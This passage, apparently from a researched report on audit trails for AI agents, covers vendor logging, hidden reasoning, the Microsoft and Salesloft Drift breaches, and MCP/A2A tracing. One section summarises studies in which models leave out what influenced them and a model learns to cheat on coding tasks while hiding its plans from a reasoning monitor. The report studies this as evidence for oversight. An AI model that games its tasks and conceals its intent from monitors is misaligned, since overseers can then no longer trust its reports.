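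A bank that runs Cowork through Bedrock has to assemble its own record. *From developer desks to the whole organization*, an AWS article reposted by traeai, names AWS's CloudTrail log as the audit tool for this setup. To keep the conversations, the bank must also turn on Bedrock's logging of prompts and replies.

The bank can also have the desktop app send telemetry to the bank's own server. Anthropic recommends this as the audit trail for firms that block the app's reports to Anthropic. By default the telemetry omits the text of messages, and Anthropic cautions that even with the text included it is not a complete record of a session. If the bank's server is down, the app keeps running, shows no error and discards the data.

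One advantage of this arrangement is that the bank holds the log and decides how long to keep it. The telemetry also includes details of the device and its folders that the Compliance API lacks. A bank that sets everything up before the first session may have a fuller record than an Enterprise customer, but one that assumes the Compliance API comes with the model will have no transcripts.

Staff can also switch between the two arrangements unless the firm locks the device to one of them. An employee using the cloud version can sign in to Anthropic's own service from the same app, and a different company then holds the records of later sessions.

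The cloud company's name on a product doesn't show who is responsible for it either. AWS customers can buy Claude through Bedrock or through "Claude Platform on AWS", which Anthropic runs. AWS excludes Claude Platform from the certifications and audit reports that cover its own services, and tells customers to do their own checks.

A firm that builds its own agent, as the bank did for loan servicing, doesn't get transcripts just by buying directly from Anthropic. Such a firm uses the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, which got a more limited Compliance API on 30 March 2026. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) explains that this API logs events such as creating an API key or downloading a file, but not interactions with the model. If the bank's loan agent had called Claude this way, the API could have shown who created the agent's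 key, but not what the agent read or wrote. An employee's conversation with Cowork is now generally easier to retrieve from Anthropic than the work of an unattended agent the firm built itself.

### What other vendors give business customers

The table compares these products with three others. OpenAI's entry concerns its service for developers, so the closest comparison is with the Claude Platform.

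| Product | Content or metadata | On by default? | Plan and retention | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise, Compliance API | Events, and the text of chats and agent sessions | No | Enterprise plan. Events for six years; sessions on users' machines for six years by default, or at most 30 days with HIPAA settings | December 2026 |
| Claude Platform, Compliance API | Events only | No | Developer account. Six years | December 2026 |
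| OpenAI, service for developers | Abuse-monitoring logs that may include prompts and replies; stored sessions for agents that OpenAI runs | Yes for the abuse-monitoring logs | Developer account. Logs for up to 30 days, or none under a zero data retention agreement; stored sessions until the customer deletes them | December 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Agent Platform audit logs | Records of operations: configuration changes, model calls, session events, code the agent runs | Only configuration changes | Google Cloud account. The customer must enable "Data Access" logs for the rest | December 2026 |
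| UiPath, AI audit page | Inputs and outputs, with date, user, model and status | Yes, but the customer can turn off prompt saving | On screen for 60 days. Export for 90 days, or 180 on the more expensive licence. Archived for two or three years | December 2026 |

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs are a different kind of record from the others, because OpenAI keeps them to detect misuse of its models.

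The default setting can matter more than the retention period. Anthropic's six-year retention period is far longer than UiPath's export period, but if the bank had bought either product and left the log settings alone, it could have exported a record on day 75 only from UiPath.

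## Hidden reasoning: why the record of a decision is harder to get than the record of an action

Anthropic's transcripts of Cowork sessions leave out the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. They restate the request, try an approach, check the result and sometimes start again. The chain of thought is the obvious place for the bank to look for the cause of its agent's mistake.

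A model provider has to return the tool call in readable form because the customer's software carries it out. The agent works just as well if nobody outside the provider can read the reasoning. The provider can therefore return the reasoning in full, as a summary, encrypted so that only the provider can read it, or not at all. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, includes an example in which an agent repairs a login fault. The response names the editing tool and the file it will change, but the reasoning field is blank.

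### What customers receive

The table covers three providers' developer services and is based on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's current documentation, and Google's *Gemini thinking*. None of the providers returns the full text of the reasoning in readable form.

| Provider | Readable reasoning by default | If the customer asks | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models; a summary on earlier ones | A summary, which a different model writes | With every block of reasoning |
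| OpenAI | None | A summary, though OpenAI may first have to verify the customer's organisation | When OpenAI does not store the response, as under zero data retention |
| Google | None | A summary | With every block of reasoning |

A customer that wants a summary of the model's reasoning has to request it when calling the model. At the bank, the agent platform makes that call, so the platform's vendor may decide whether a summary exists. If the vendor kept the default settings, the bank will have no summary on day 75, however long anyone keeps the logs.

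Changing models can also remove reasoning summaries from a log without causing an error. A firm that moved its agent from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and kept its old display settings would have started collecting blank fields instead of summaries. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the field blank is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes searching saved sessions for the model's reasoning and finding only an encrypted string of 600 characters.

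On Google's service, a blank summary may mean that the customer turned summaries off, the request was too simple to need one, or the reasoning consisted of images. Copilot's empty AccessedResources field was similarly ambiguous, although Google documents the possible causes of a blank summary.

The customer's software sends the encrypted copy back on the next turn, and the provider decrypts it for the model so that the agent can continue. The bank could store these copies on its own server for years and never be able to read the reasoning in them.

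Storing encrypted reasoning has a risk too, because a firm can't remove personal data from text it can't read. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered the hidden text from 315,320 encrypted blocks that developers had posted publicly in their session logs (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords. Those numbers are small relative to the number of blocks, but the developers had no way to check the hidden text before publishing it.

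Asking the model to repeat its reasoning may not help an investigator much either. Several of Anthropic's newest models may refuse such a request, and the service labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

As a partial substitute, some of those models can write short progress notes between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. In the login example, the agent reports that it is editing the file because the software never renews an expired token. At the bank, a note such as "Borrower wants a pause, updating the schedule" would have exposed the misreading at once. But the customer has to ask for these notes as well, and the model can skip them. Anthropic warns that the models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, which are also the hardest runs to reconstruct.

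Firms that need the full reasoning can get it from some other models, such as gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host these models to return the full reasoning unless the customer excludes it. A bank that ran such a model on its own machines could keep all of the reasoning, though the agent would probably be less capable.

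### The reasons providers give

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement, gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning from customers: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI could not train it to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished result.

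Later explanations for hiding the reasoning are shorter. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users see only summaries of the reasoning from two later models, o3 and o4-mini, "for safety". Anthropic describes its summaries as "preventing misuse". Neither phrase names a particular harm, but other documents do. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning if a customer moves it to another organisation or to a less capable model, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation".

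Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can distill them without permission, and chains of thought are especially useful for this because they contain the working as well as the answer.

In February 2026 three companies reported attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000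 prompts that tried to make the Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, apparently to copy it in languages other than English. Google regards this as a form of intellectual property theft.

The companies giving these accounts have an interest in how others respond. Anthropic, for instance, uses its post to argue for export controls on AI chips. But the companies' worry about copying is easy to believe, because copying would save a competitor a great deal of time and money.

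It is less clear how much copying the secrecy prevents, but it probably makes copying slower and more expensive without stopping it. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges Anthropic counted, was after coding and tool use, and every customer can read Claude's code and tool calls. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which yields training material without access to Claude's actual reasoning. The actual reasoning is presumably better, since Moonshot tried to reconstruct it.

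The concern also applies much more strongly to bulk access than to a single investigation. A rival needs many thousands of examples, while the bank needs only what its agent wrote before it changed one loan. If the bank had kept the encrypted block, the provider could in principle decrypt that block alone, even after deleting its own copy. Anthropic has allowed for exceptions before. In *使用擴展思考進行構建*, the Chinese edition of an earlier guide, Anthropic told customers in May 2026 to contact its sales team if they needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases". It is unclear whether that offer extends to the newest models.

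Case-by-case access would carry some risk. The provider would have to check that each request came from a real bank with a real complaint, and Anthropic's experience with fraudulent accounts suggests that some requests would be fake.

### What 30 agent products disclose

Model providers set the limit on what anyone can see, but the company that makes the agent decides how much of that reaches the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used products across 45 fields of information. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations available by the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and about a quarter replied, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

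Ten of the 30 products showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with its reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. For many of the business products, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs at all. In a separate field on usage monitoring, they found that 12 of the 30 offered no monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Those 12 may overlap with the 16 that showed reasoning, so the figures can't be added.

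Even the ten products with detailed traces might not have helped the bank. The Index's field covers how users can see what an agent is doing, live or afterwards, so a trace shown only on an employee's screen would count even if the employer could not export it later. Visible reasoning may also be a summary rather than the full text. The Index's sample entry for Claude Code calls its chain of thought visible, "albeit summarized".

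The Index also covers evidence that other companies might collect about an agent's actions. Seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers, meaning a fixed name that the agent gives to websites and a list of the internet addresses it uses. Six used names resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits would look like a person's in a website's log. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that a request came from that product.

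A study of public documents can't show that a product lacks a feature, because a vendor may describe its logs only to paying customers or agree by contract to provide them. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and reserved "None" for confirmed absence.

The documents can also make a product look better than it is. For example, a study based on documents would have counted Microsoft as recording the Copilot Studio events that Datadog could not find. The Index leaves out agents built for a single line of work, such as legal analysis, so its proportions may not hold for products designed for banks or hospitals. It also predates Anthropic's session transcripts. The Index is better evidence of what a buyer could learn before signing a contract than of what an investigator could obtain afterwards.

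### How far reasoning text counts as evidence

Even if the provider gave the bank the full chain of thought, the bank would still have to ask whether the text reflected what led the agent to start the pause.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

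A factor's absence from the text is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading policy document caused the mistake, and the chain of thought does not mention the document. If the chain of thought mentions such influences 25% of the time and never mentions one that had no effect, the formula used earlier for missing Copilot records lowers the probability to about 43%. Obtaining the most closely guarded record in the whole chain would have moved the bank's estimate by only about seven percentage points.

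The 25% figure comes from quiz questions and a model from early 2025, so the bank could not assume that it applied to its own agent. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but a long task gives it more reason to work things out in writing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs, because the first model often wrote down what it was about to do.

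However, when the researchers trained the model not to write such plans, it eventually learned to cheat without writing them down. This supports OpenAI's 2024 argument and is a real objection to giving auditors routine access. If providers expected customers and courts to read the reasoning, they would have a motive to train their models to produce text that reads well, which could make it less useful to everyone, including the providers' own safety teams.

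Summaries are weaker evidence than the original reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the model that writes them did not make the decision. Panfilov and colleagues found the hidden text more detailed than the summaries. If a summary omits the policy document, the bank can't tell whether the document was absent from the original reasoning or the summarising model cut it.

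Reasoning text is still useful as a source of leads. If the chain of thought contained "the borrower is asking for a pause", the bank could compare that with the borrower's message and see the misreading. It could then look for the cause in the instructions and documents the agent had read.

### Decision evidence that the bank can keep itself

A decision log should also include those instructions and documents. The provider's secrecy about reasoning does not prevent this, because the bank or its agent platform sends them to the model and either can keep a copy. The bank can also check their accuracy, which it cannot do for the chain of thought, by comparing the logged policy document with the version in its own files.

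With a complete copy of the inputs, the bank could run its own version of the hint experiment. It would give the agent the same message, instructions and loan data in a test system, first with the original policy document and then with a corrected version. If the agent started a pause in 18 of 20 runs with the original and in 1 of 20 with the correction, the bank would have good evidence that the wording caused the mistake, without reading any of the model's reasoning.

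The test has practical limits. The bank would need the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn or changed by then. It would need many runs, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs and Anthropic's newer models do not let customers adjust the settings that control this randomness. It would also have to repeat the task from the beginning, because if a customer edits an earlier part of a conversation, Anthropic's newest models can reject the request and OpenAI's discard the reasoning that followed the edit.

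Neither the model's reasoning nor a repeated run can show whether a person approved an action. Products differ in when they ask for approval. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, in which case there is no approval to record.

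Even if the bank's agent had written in its chain of thought that someone had approved the pause, the bank would still need the platform's record of who clicked "approve" and when.

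## Logs sold as an extra: the 2023 Microsoft email breach and the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach

The bank can save its agent's inputs, but it can't record events inside a vendor's service, such as a program reading a mailbox. The record it gets of those events may depend on which licence it bought. In two large breaches, customers who had not paid for detailed logs had much less evidence of what the attackers had taken. The 2023 breach of Microsoft-hosted email involved no AI agents, but in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers used the access that companies had given to an AI chat agent.

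### How the State Department noticed the 2023 email breach

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge credentials that Microsoft's email service accepted. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

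The State Department was the first victim to notice. Its security staff had written an alert based on MailItemsAccessed, an event that Microsoft logs when a person or program opens items in a mailbox. The event includes an identifier for the application, and in mid-June it showed an application that did not normally read the department's mail. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) says the two agencies knew of no other log or event that would have revealed the activity. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

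Microsoft provided the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers with its premium audit product, which the State Department had through a top-tier government licence. Few if any of the other victims had it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that examined major cyber incidents.

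To catch the hackers, an organisation had to analyse the log as well as buy it. The State Department had three years' experience of writing alerts like the one that caught them, and that alert had produced false alarms before. The board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it was so large. Even if every victim had owned the premium licence, most would probably still have missed the breach. The licence mattered more afterwards, when victims tried to find out what the hackers had read.

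Microsoft told the US Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was a victim of the breach. Commerce asked for the logs, and Microsoft switched on premium logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce did not have the premium logging licence at the time.

Microsoft told Commerce that some of its findings came from other internal logs it used to track attackers. Commerce asked for those too, to make its own assessment, and received parts of its own audit log and a list of internet addresses to search for. Commerce had good reason to check, because Microsoft's first reports dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs Microsoft supplied later showed the hackers in Commerce's data on 6 June. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British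 victims also lacked the premium logs.

Customers could not have answered some questions about the breach under any licence. Microsoft itself did not have the logs to establish how or when the hackers had stolen its key. The board also heard that the breach might have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based that date on logs normally kept for 30 days.

### What Microsoft moved into the standard tier

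In July 2023, a week after CISA and the FBI urged organisations to buy the premium logs, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that standard customers would get many of them at no extra cost. CISA had been working with Microsoft on this for over a year, so the breach may have hastened the change more than caused it. The table shows what standard customers gained and what Microsoft kept for premium customers.

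| | Standard, before | Standard, after | Premium, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of mailbox items opened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record of what users searched for in email and files | No | Yes, if the customer switches it on | Yes, if the customer switches it on |
| Default retention period | 90 days | 180 days | One year, with an option of up to ten |
| Getting the data out | Basic | Basic | Broader export and a faster connection for other software |

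The rollout began in September 2023. Microsoft had given government customers priority, but federal agencies without the premium licence, other than a pilot group, had to wait until February 2024. Microsoft called the search records critical for tracing attackers but left them turned off by default.

Directions on Microsoft (2023), an independent analyst firm, pointed out that Microsoft had not made log data free for all business customers. Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023) noted that the premium product, which CISA had just recommended, kept records for a year, twice as long as the new standard tier.

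The board went further in March 2024, writing that cloud providers should stop selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package. It recommended a minimum standard under which any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider itself, would create a log entry available to the customer at no extra charge for at least six months. Microsoft's 180 days roughly match that period, but its list of about 30 newly included event types is narrower than "any access". Including an event in the free tier also doesn't ensure that the log records it, as the later faults in Copilot's records showed.

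### Drift: stolen access to an agent's accounts

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing, made by Salesloft. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records and support cases. The connection used access tokens, which let software work in an account without a person logging in. Attackers stole these tokens from Salesloft and used them to export data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025).

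The attackers got the agent's access directly from the tokens, so they did not need to deceive it. Even a complete record of Drift's conversations and reasoning would therefore not have shown the theft.

The companies described the scale of the breach differently. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesforce said "a small number of customers" were affected, in a statement quoted in BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift*. Both can be true, because Google counted possible victims and 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers, but a Drift customer who read only Salesforce's statement would probably have worried less. Palo Alto Networks, itself a victim, put the number affected in the hundreds in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party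 Drift Application Incident Response* (2025).

The known extent of the breach also grew. On 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's assessment that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It now advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as potentially stolen.

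### What the victims could find out

No company's records covered the whole breach. Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated for Salesloft and traced the attackers to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub, which they had used between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or what they did in the company's systems. Drift's customers had no log of that stage and had to rely on Salesloft's statements.

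Salesforce's systems held the evidence of what the attackers took. The attackers had deleted the jobs that ran their queries, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues told victims to check Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection, especially UniqueQuery events, which record the queries.

Salesforce customers must buy either a separate Event Monitoring add-on or a larger security package called Shield to get full access to these logs, according to Salesforce's *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring*. Other customers get a handful of basic event types, such as logins, and can retrieve them for only one day. By the time Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, the basic event files for 8 to 18 August would already have expired.

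Google also advised victims to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the queries the attackers had used. Google did not say in its post whether Salesforce would provide them to customers without the add-on. If Salesforce did, those customers were better off than the Commerce Department, because their records existed and the vendor could still release them. But they had to request the records and wait, while customers with the add-on could search them directly.

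The queries mattered because the attackers were looking for passwords and access keys in the stolen data. A firm that knew which fields the attackers had exported could change the credentials stored there and warn the people affected. Without that information, it had to assume the attackers had taken everything Drift could read. Salesforce gives an invented example in which the UniqueQuery logs show that an intruder copied the entire contact list.

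Even a customer with the add-on had to separate the attackers' queries from Drift's own, since both appeared under the same login, as in the bank's "loan-ops" problem. Google helped by publishing the internet addresses and software names that the attackers had used. Without them, a customer might have seen only that Drift was reading sales records, as it was supposed to.

Some firms also had to question their other suppliers. The security company Sophos used Drift but had not connected it to Salesforce. It still contacted the companies that process its data and had their own links to Drift. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) states that, as of 3 September, Salesforce and 6sense had confirmed they were not affected, and Sophos was still waiting for an answer from Eloqua. An Event Monitoring subscription would not have shown Sophos whether a supplier was affected, because the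 data in doubt was in another company's systems.

### What a log costs

Vendors rarely publish a price for logs alone. Kanerika's *Microsoft Purview licensing* gives US list prices from August 2026 of $60 per user per month for Microsoft's top business licence, or $12 for the Purview Suite, a compliance package that customers can add to the licence below it. At $12, a bank with 10,000 staff would pay $1.44 million a year. That would include premium logs, but most of the money would pay for other tools, so the total is a poor guide to what the logs cost to produce. Microsoft also sells a narrower add-on for audit and legal searches, but publishes no list price for it, according to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts.

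Microsoft's charges for audit records from other companies' AI products are better evidence. *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (Mitra, 2025) lists a price of $15 per million records from products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, including 180 days' storage. At that rate, the 13 million tool-call events that Elastic collected in two months would have cost $195, though Elastic kept its own log and the figure only gives a sense of scale. Microsoft presumably doesn't expect to lose money on each record, so taking in a basic record and storing it for six months probably costs very little.

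Checking the records' contents costs much more. On the same price list, Microsoft charges $300 to $500 to scan a million text records of up to 1,000 characters each for risky or improper content.

Free logs can also raise a customer's costs elsewhere. Many firms copy their logs into a separate system that searches them and raises alerts. They often pay that system's vendor by the volume of data. Microsoft's newly free logs could increase the data flowing into such a system by up to ten times, as ckahsen warned agencies in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* (2024), a post on Microsoft's site.

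The US government has also struggled with these costs. Its 2021 rules told agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for a year in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. In May 2026 the White House budget office replaced those rules, partly to contain costs, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Some of the old requirements "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies", according to the new memo, as quoted in GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. The memo singled out the storage of vast quantities of logs with no clear use. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA's advice on meeting the new rules includes moving records to cheaper storage once nobody needs to search them immediately, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works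 beyond government*.

Firms may also have to pay to move their own records between vendors' systems. Elastic's *Data access* compares what six security vendors required for this in September 2026. CrowdStrike sold continuous export of its raw data as an add-on, and Palo Alto Networks sold two add-ons for different kinds of data. Splunk included export in its price. Elastic competes with these companies and gave its own product the top rating, though it links each claim to the vendor's documentation.

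These charges most affect firms whose agents work across several vendors. Microsoft's *Purview billing models* still showed in 2026 that the company included standard audit records for its own AI products in its licences but charged for records from other companies' products. A bank that used only Microsoft's agents could therefore search all their records in one place for no extra fee, but it would have to pay to add records from ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft can fairly reply that customers have already paid for its own products' logs through their licences and that handling a competitor's data is an additional service, but combining records still costs more when they come from different companies.

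### Whether basic logs should be free

CISA noted in 2024 that under its secure-by-design guidance, which sets out how software makers should protect their customers, good audit logs should be free and work without any setup by the customer. Writing for CISA in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, Goldstein argued that charging for necessary logs leaves organisations unable to investigate intrusions properly. The Commerce Department's experience supports this, since it discovered which record it needed only after the breach, when it was too late to buy one.

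The State Department's log also helped organisations that had not paid for it, because the department's report led Microsoft to the other 21 victims. A firm choosing a licence has little reason to consider such benefits to others, so fewer firms will buy detailed logs than would be best for customers as a group. The breach also resulted from a failure in Microsoft's own security, which the State Department had paid Microsoft extra to be able to detect.

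In its July 2023 announcement, Microsoft argued for giving customers a choice because they differ in where they store their logs, how they analyse them and how long they keep them. It also pointed out that logs don't prevent attacks by themselves. Mitra later defended charging for AI records by volume, arguing that AI use is less closely tied to individual users, so customers should pay for what they use. Vendors could also cite the board's finding that few organisations studied the mailbox log, and argue that if every licence included every log, many customers would be paying for records they never opened.

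That argument works better for analysis, fast export and storage over many years, where customers do have different needs, than for creating the records and keeping them for the first few months. A customer that turns out to need better analysis can usually buy it later, but only if the records exist. A log that nobody has read can still be useful after a breach, because an outside investigator can read it then. The board made much the same distinction, accepting that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse the logs they received for free.

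A vendor might object that free logging would cost more as agents spread, because an agent can produce far more records than a person. If the bank's agent handled 10,000 loan requests a month and left 1,000 audit records for each, recording them all would cost $150 a month at Microsoft's published rate for other companies' AI products.

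## MCP and A2A: connecting agents without a shared record, and proposals to create one

A bank that has paid for every vendor's logs still has to work out which entries belong to the same task. To do that, it depends on the identifiers that companies pass to each other. Two open standards now govern many of those exchanges. MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A lets one company's agent pass a task to another's. Developers download MCP's main code libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Companies can trace a task across both standards if they all choose to, but neither standard requires it.

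### A loan change as an MCP call

When the bank's agent started the payment pause, the agent platform sent a request to the bank's tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the format. The request names the tool, for example "change_schedule", and gives its arguments, which here would be a loan number and a three-month period. The reply contains the result and a flag that shows whether the tool failed.

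Each request also has an ID, which the sender uses to match the reply to it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the ID to be unique only among the sender's requests that are still waiting for a reply. The platform can therefore reuse an ID after receiving the reply, and an investigator who searches the tool server's log for request 2 may find thousands of requests with that ID.

The other required fields give the protocol version and the features that the calling software supports. None identifies the borrower, the employee or the particular run of the agent. The calling software should normally add its own name and version, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions. The caller's access token may give the tool server more information, though in the bank's case it would lead only to the shared "loan-ops" login.

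The previous version of MCP had another field that could help, a session identifier. A server reached over the web could issue one, and the caller then repeated it with every request. The version of 28 July 2026 removed it so that any copy of a server can handle any request, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). This makes large services much easier to run. A server that needs to link several calls must now create its own identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

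The bank could use a case number in the same way. This would help an investigator more than a session identifier, which covered a connection and might include several customers' requests. But the bank would have to design its system to include the case number and rely on the model to copy it correctly from one call to the next. It is safer to have ordinary software attach an identifier to each call.

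Retries also cause confusion. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the calling software has to repeat the request under a new ID, even though the loan system may already have carried out the original. The log could then contain two requests for the same pause without showing that one was a repeat.

A tool can also request confirmation before it acts. The server replies that it needs more input, and the calling software collects the answer and resends the call with the answer attached. This could have given the bank the record it most needed on day 75. If the bank had programmed its tool server to require approval for every pause, its own system would have received the "accept" and could have logged it. The bank could also have requested the approver's name, just as the server in the specification's example requests and receives a username. However, the server can't tell from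 the answer alone whether a person gave it. The repeated call also has a new ID, so the server needs to include its own identifier to link the approval to the original request.

### Logging and trace identifiers in MCP

MCP's security guidance recommends that the calling software log tool use for audit purposes. Its requirements for servers cover input checks, access control, rate limits and output cleaning, but not logging. At the bank, the calling software belongs to the agent platform and the server belongs to the bank. So the recommendation applied to the vendor whose log expired on day 60, and the bank complied with MCP even though its own tool server recorded nothing.

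MCP has a logging feature, but the July release deprecated it, meaning that new software should not adopt it and a later version may remove it. It will remain available for at least 12 months (Model Context Protocol, *Logging*, 2026). Auditors lose little, because the feature let a server send progress and error messages to the caller only if the caller requested them, and the messages could not contain personal information such as the borrower's name.

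Developers who want structured records should now use OpenTelemetry, the common telemetry format that Claude Cowork and several other agent products can export. OpenTelemetry links records from different systems with a trace identifier, in a format that the web standards body W3C defines in W3C's *Trace Context*. MCP's specification gives this example:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

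The longest number identifies the whole task, and the next one identifies the step that made the call. At the bank, the agent platform would create the task number when the borrower's message arrived and attach it to each MCP request. The tool server would record the task number, add a number for its own step, and pass both to the loan system. An investigator could search all three logs for the task number and use the step numbers to work out which step led to which. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the draft of the July version describes how one trace can run from the original application to whatever the tool server calls.

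All of this is optional. The July version standardized the names of the fields that carry the identifier, because a trace breaks if one company's software looks for it under a different name. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind that change covers how software should format an identifier when sending one, but doesn't require software to send it. A company can also install the right software and still record nothing. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to MCP's official Python library in March, but the library discards the traces until the operator connects it to a system that stores them.

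Engineers also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. This works well for measuring speed, but a bank that kept one trace in ten would have no trace for nine out of ten complaints.

In their March roadmap, MCP's maintainers listed audit trails among the problems that companies were running into, along with single sign-on and gateways (Model Context Protocol, 2026). No working group existed for these problems at the time. The maintainers expected most solutions to be optional extensions, to avoid making the basic protocol "heavier for everyone else". That concern is reasonable because the standard also serves hobbyists running a tool on their own laptop.

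Five months later, most of the work for businesses had gone into authorisation, the rules for what a caller may do. The new roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes agent identity among its five priorities, but not audit trails. The maintainers want servers to recognise individual agents that act for an absent user or hand part of their authority to another agent. That could help with the "loan-ops" problem, because the tool server could identify which agent had called it, though it would still have no information about why the agent made the call or which earlier steps the call belonged to.

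### Handing work to another company's agent

Now suppose the bank's agent asks another company's pricing agent for the cost of a pause instead of calculating it itself. The two agents communicate through A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, describes four things they exchange. An agent card is a file describing what the pricing agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A message carries the request. A task is the unit of work, with its own ID, and an artifact is the result.

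The bank's agent sends a message about a three-month pause, along with the loan's balance and interest rate. The pricing agent opens a task and returns an artifact containing a complete new repayment schedule, with the cost on the last line. The bank's agent treats the schedule as ready to use and applies it through the MCP call described above.

The table shows how far each field would help the bank to reconstruct what happened.

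| Standard | Field | What it can establish | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tool name and arguments | What the agent asked the loan system to do | Does not show why |
| MCP | Request ID | Which reply belongs to which request | The sender can reuse it after the reply |
| MCP | Client name and version | Which software probably made the call | Optional and unverified |
| MCP | Trace identifier | Which calls belong to one task | Optional |
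| A2A | Agent card | What the pricing agent's maker claimed it could do | Anyone could have written an unsigned card |
| A2A | Task ID | Which of the two companies' records concern the same handover | A further handover has a different ID |
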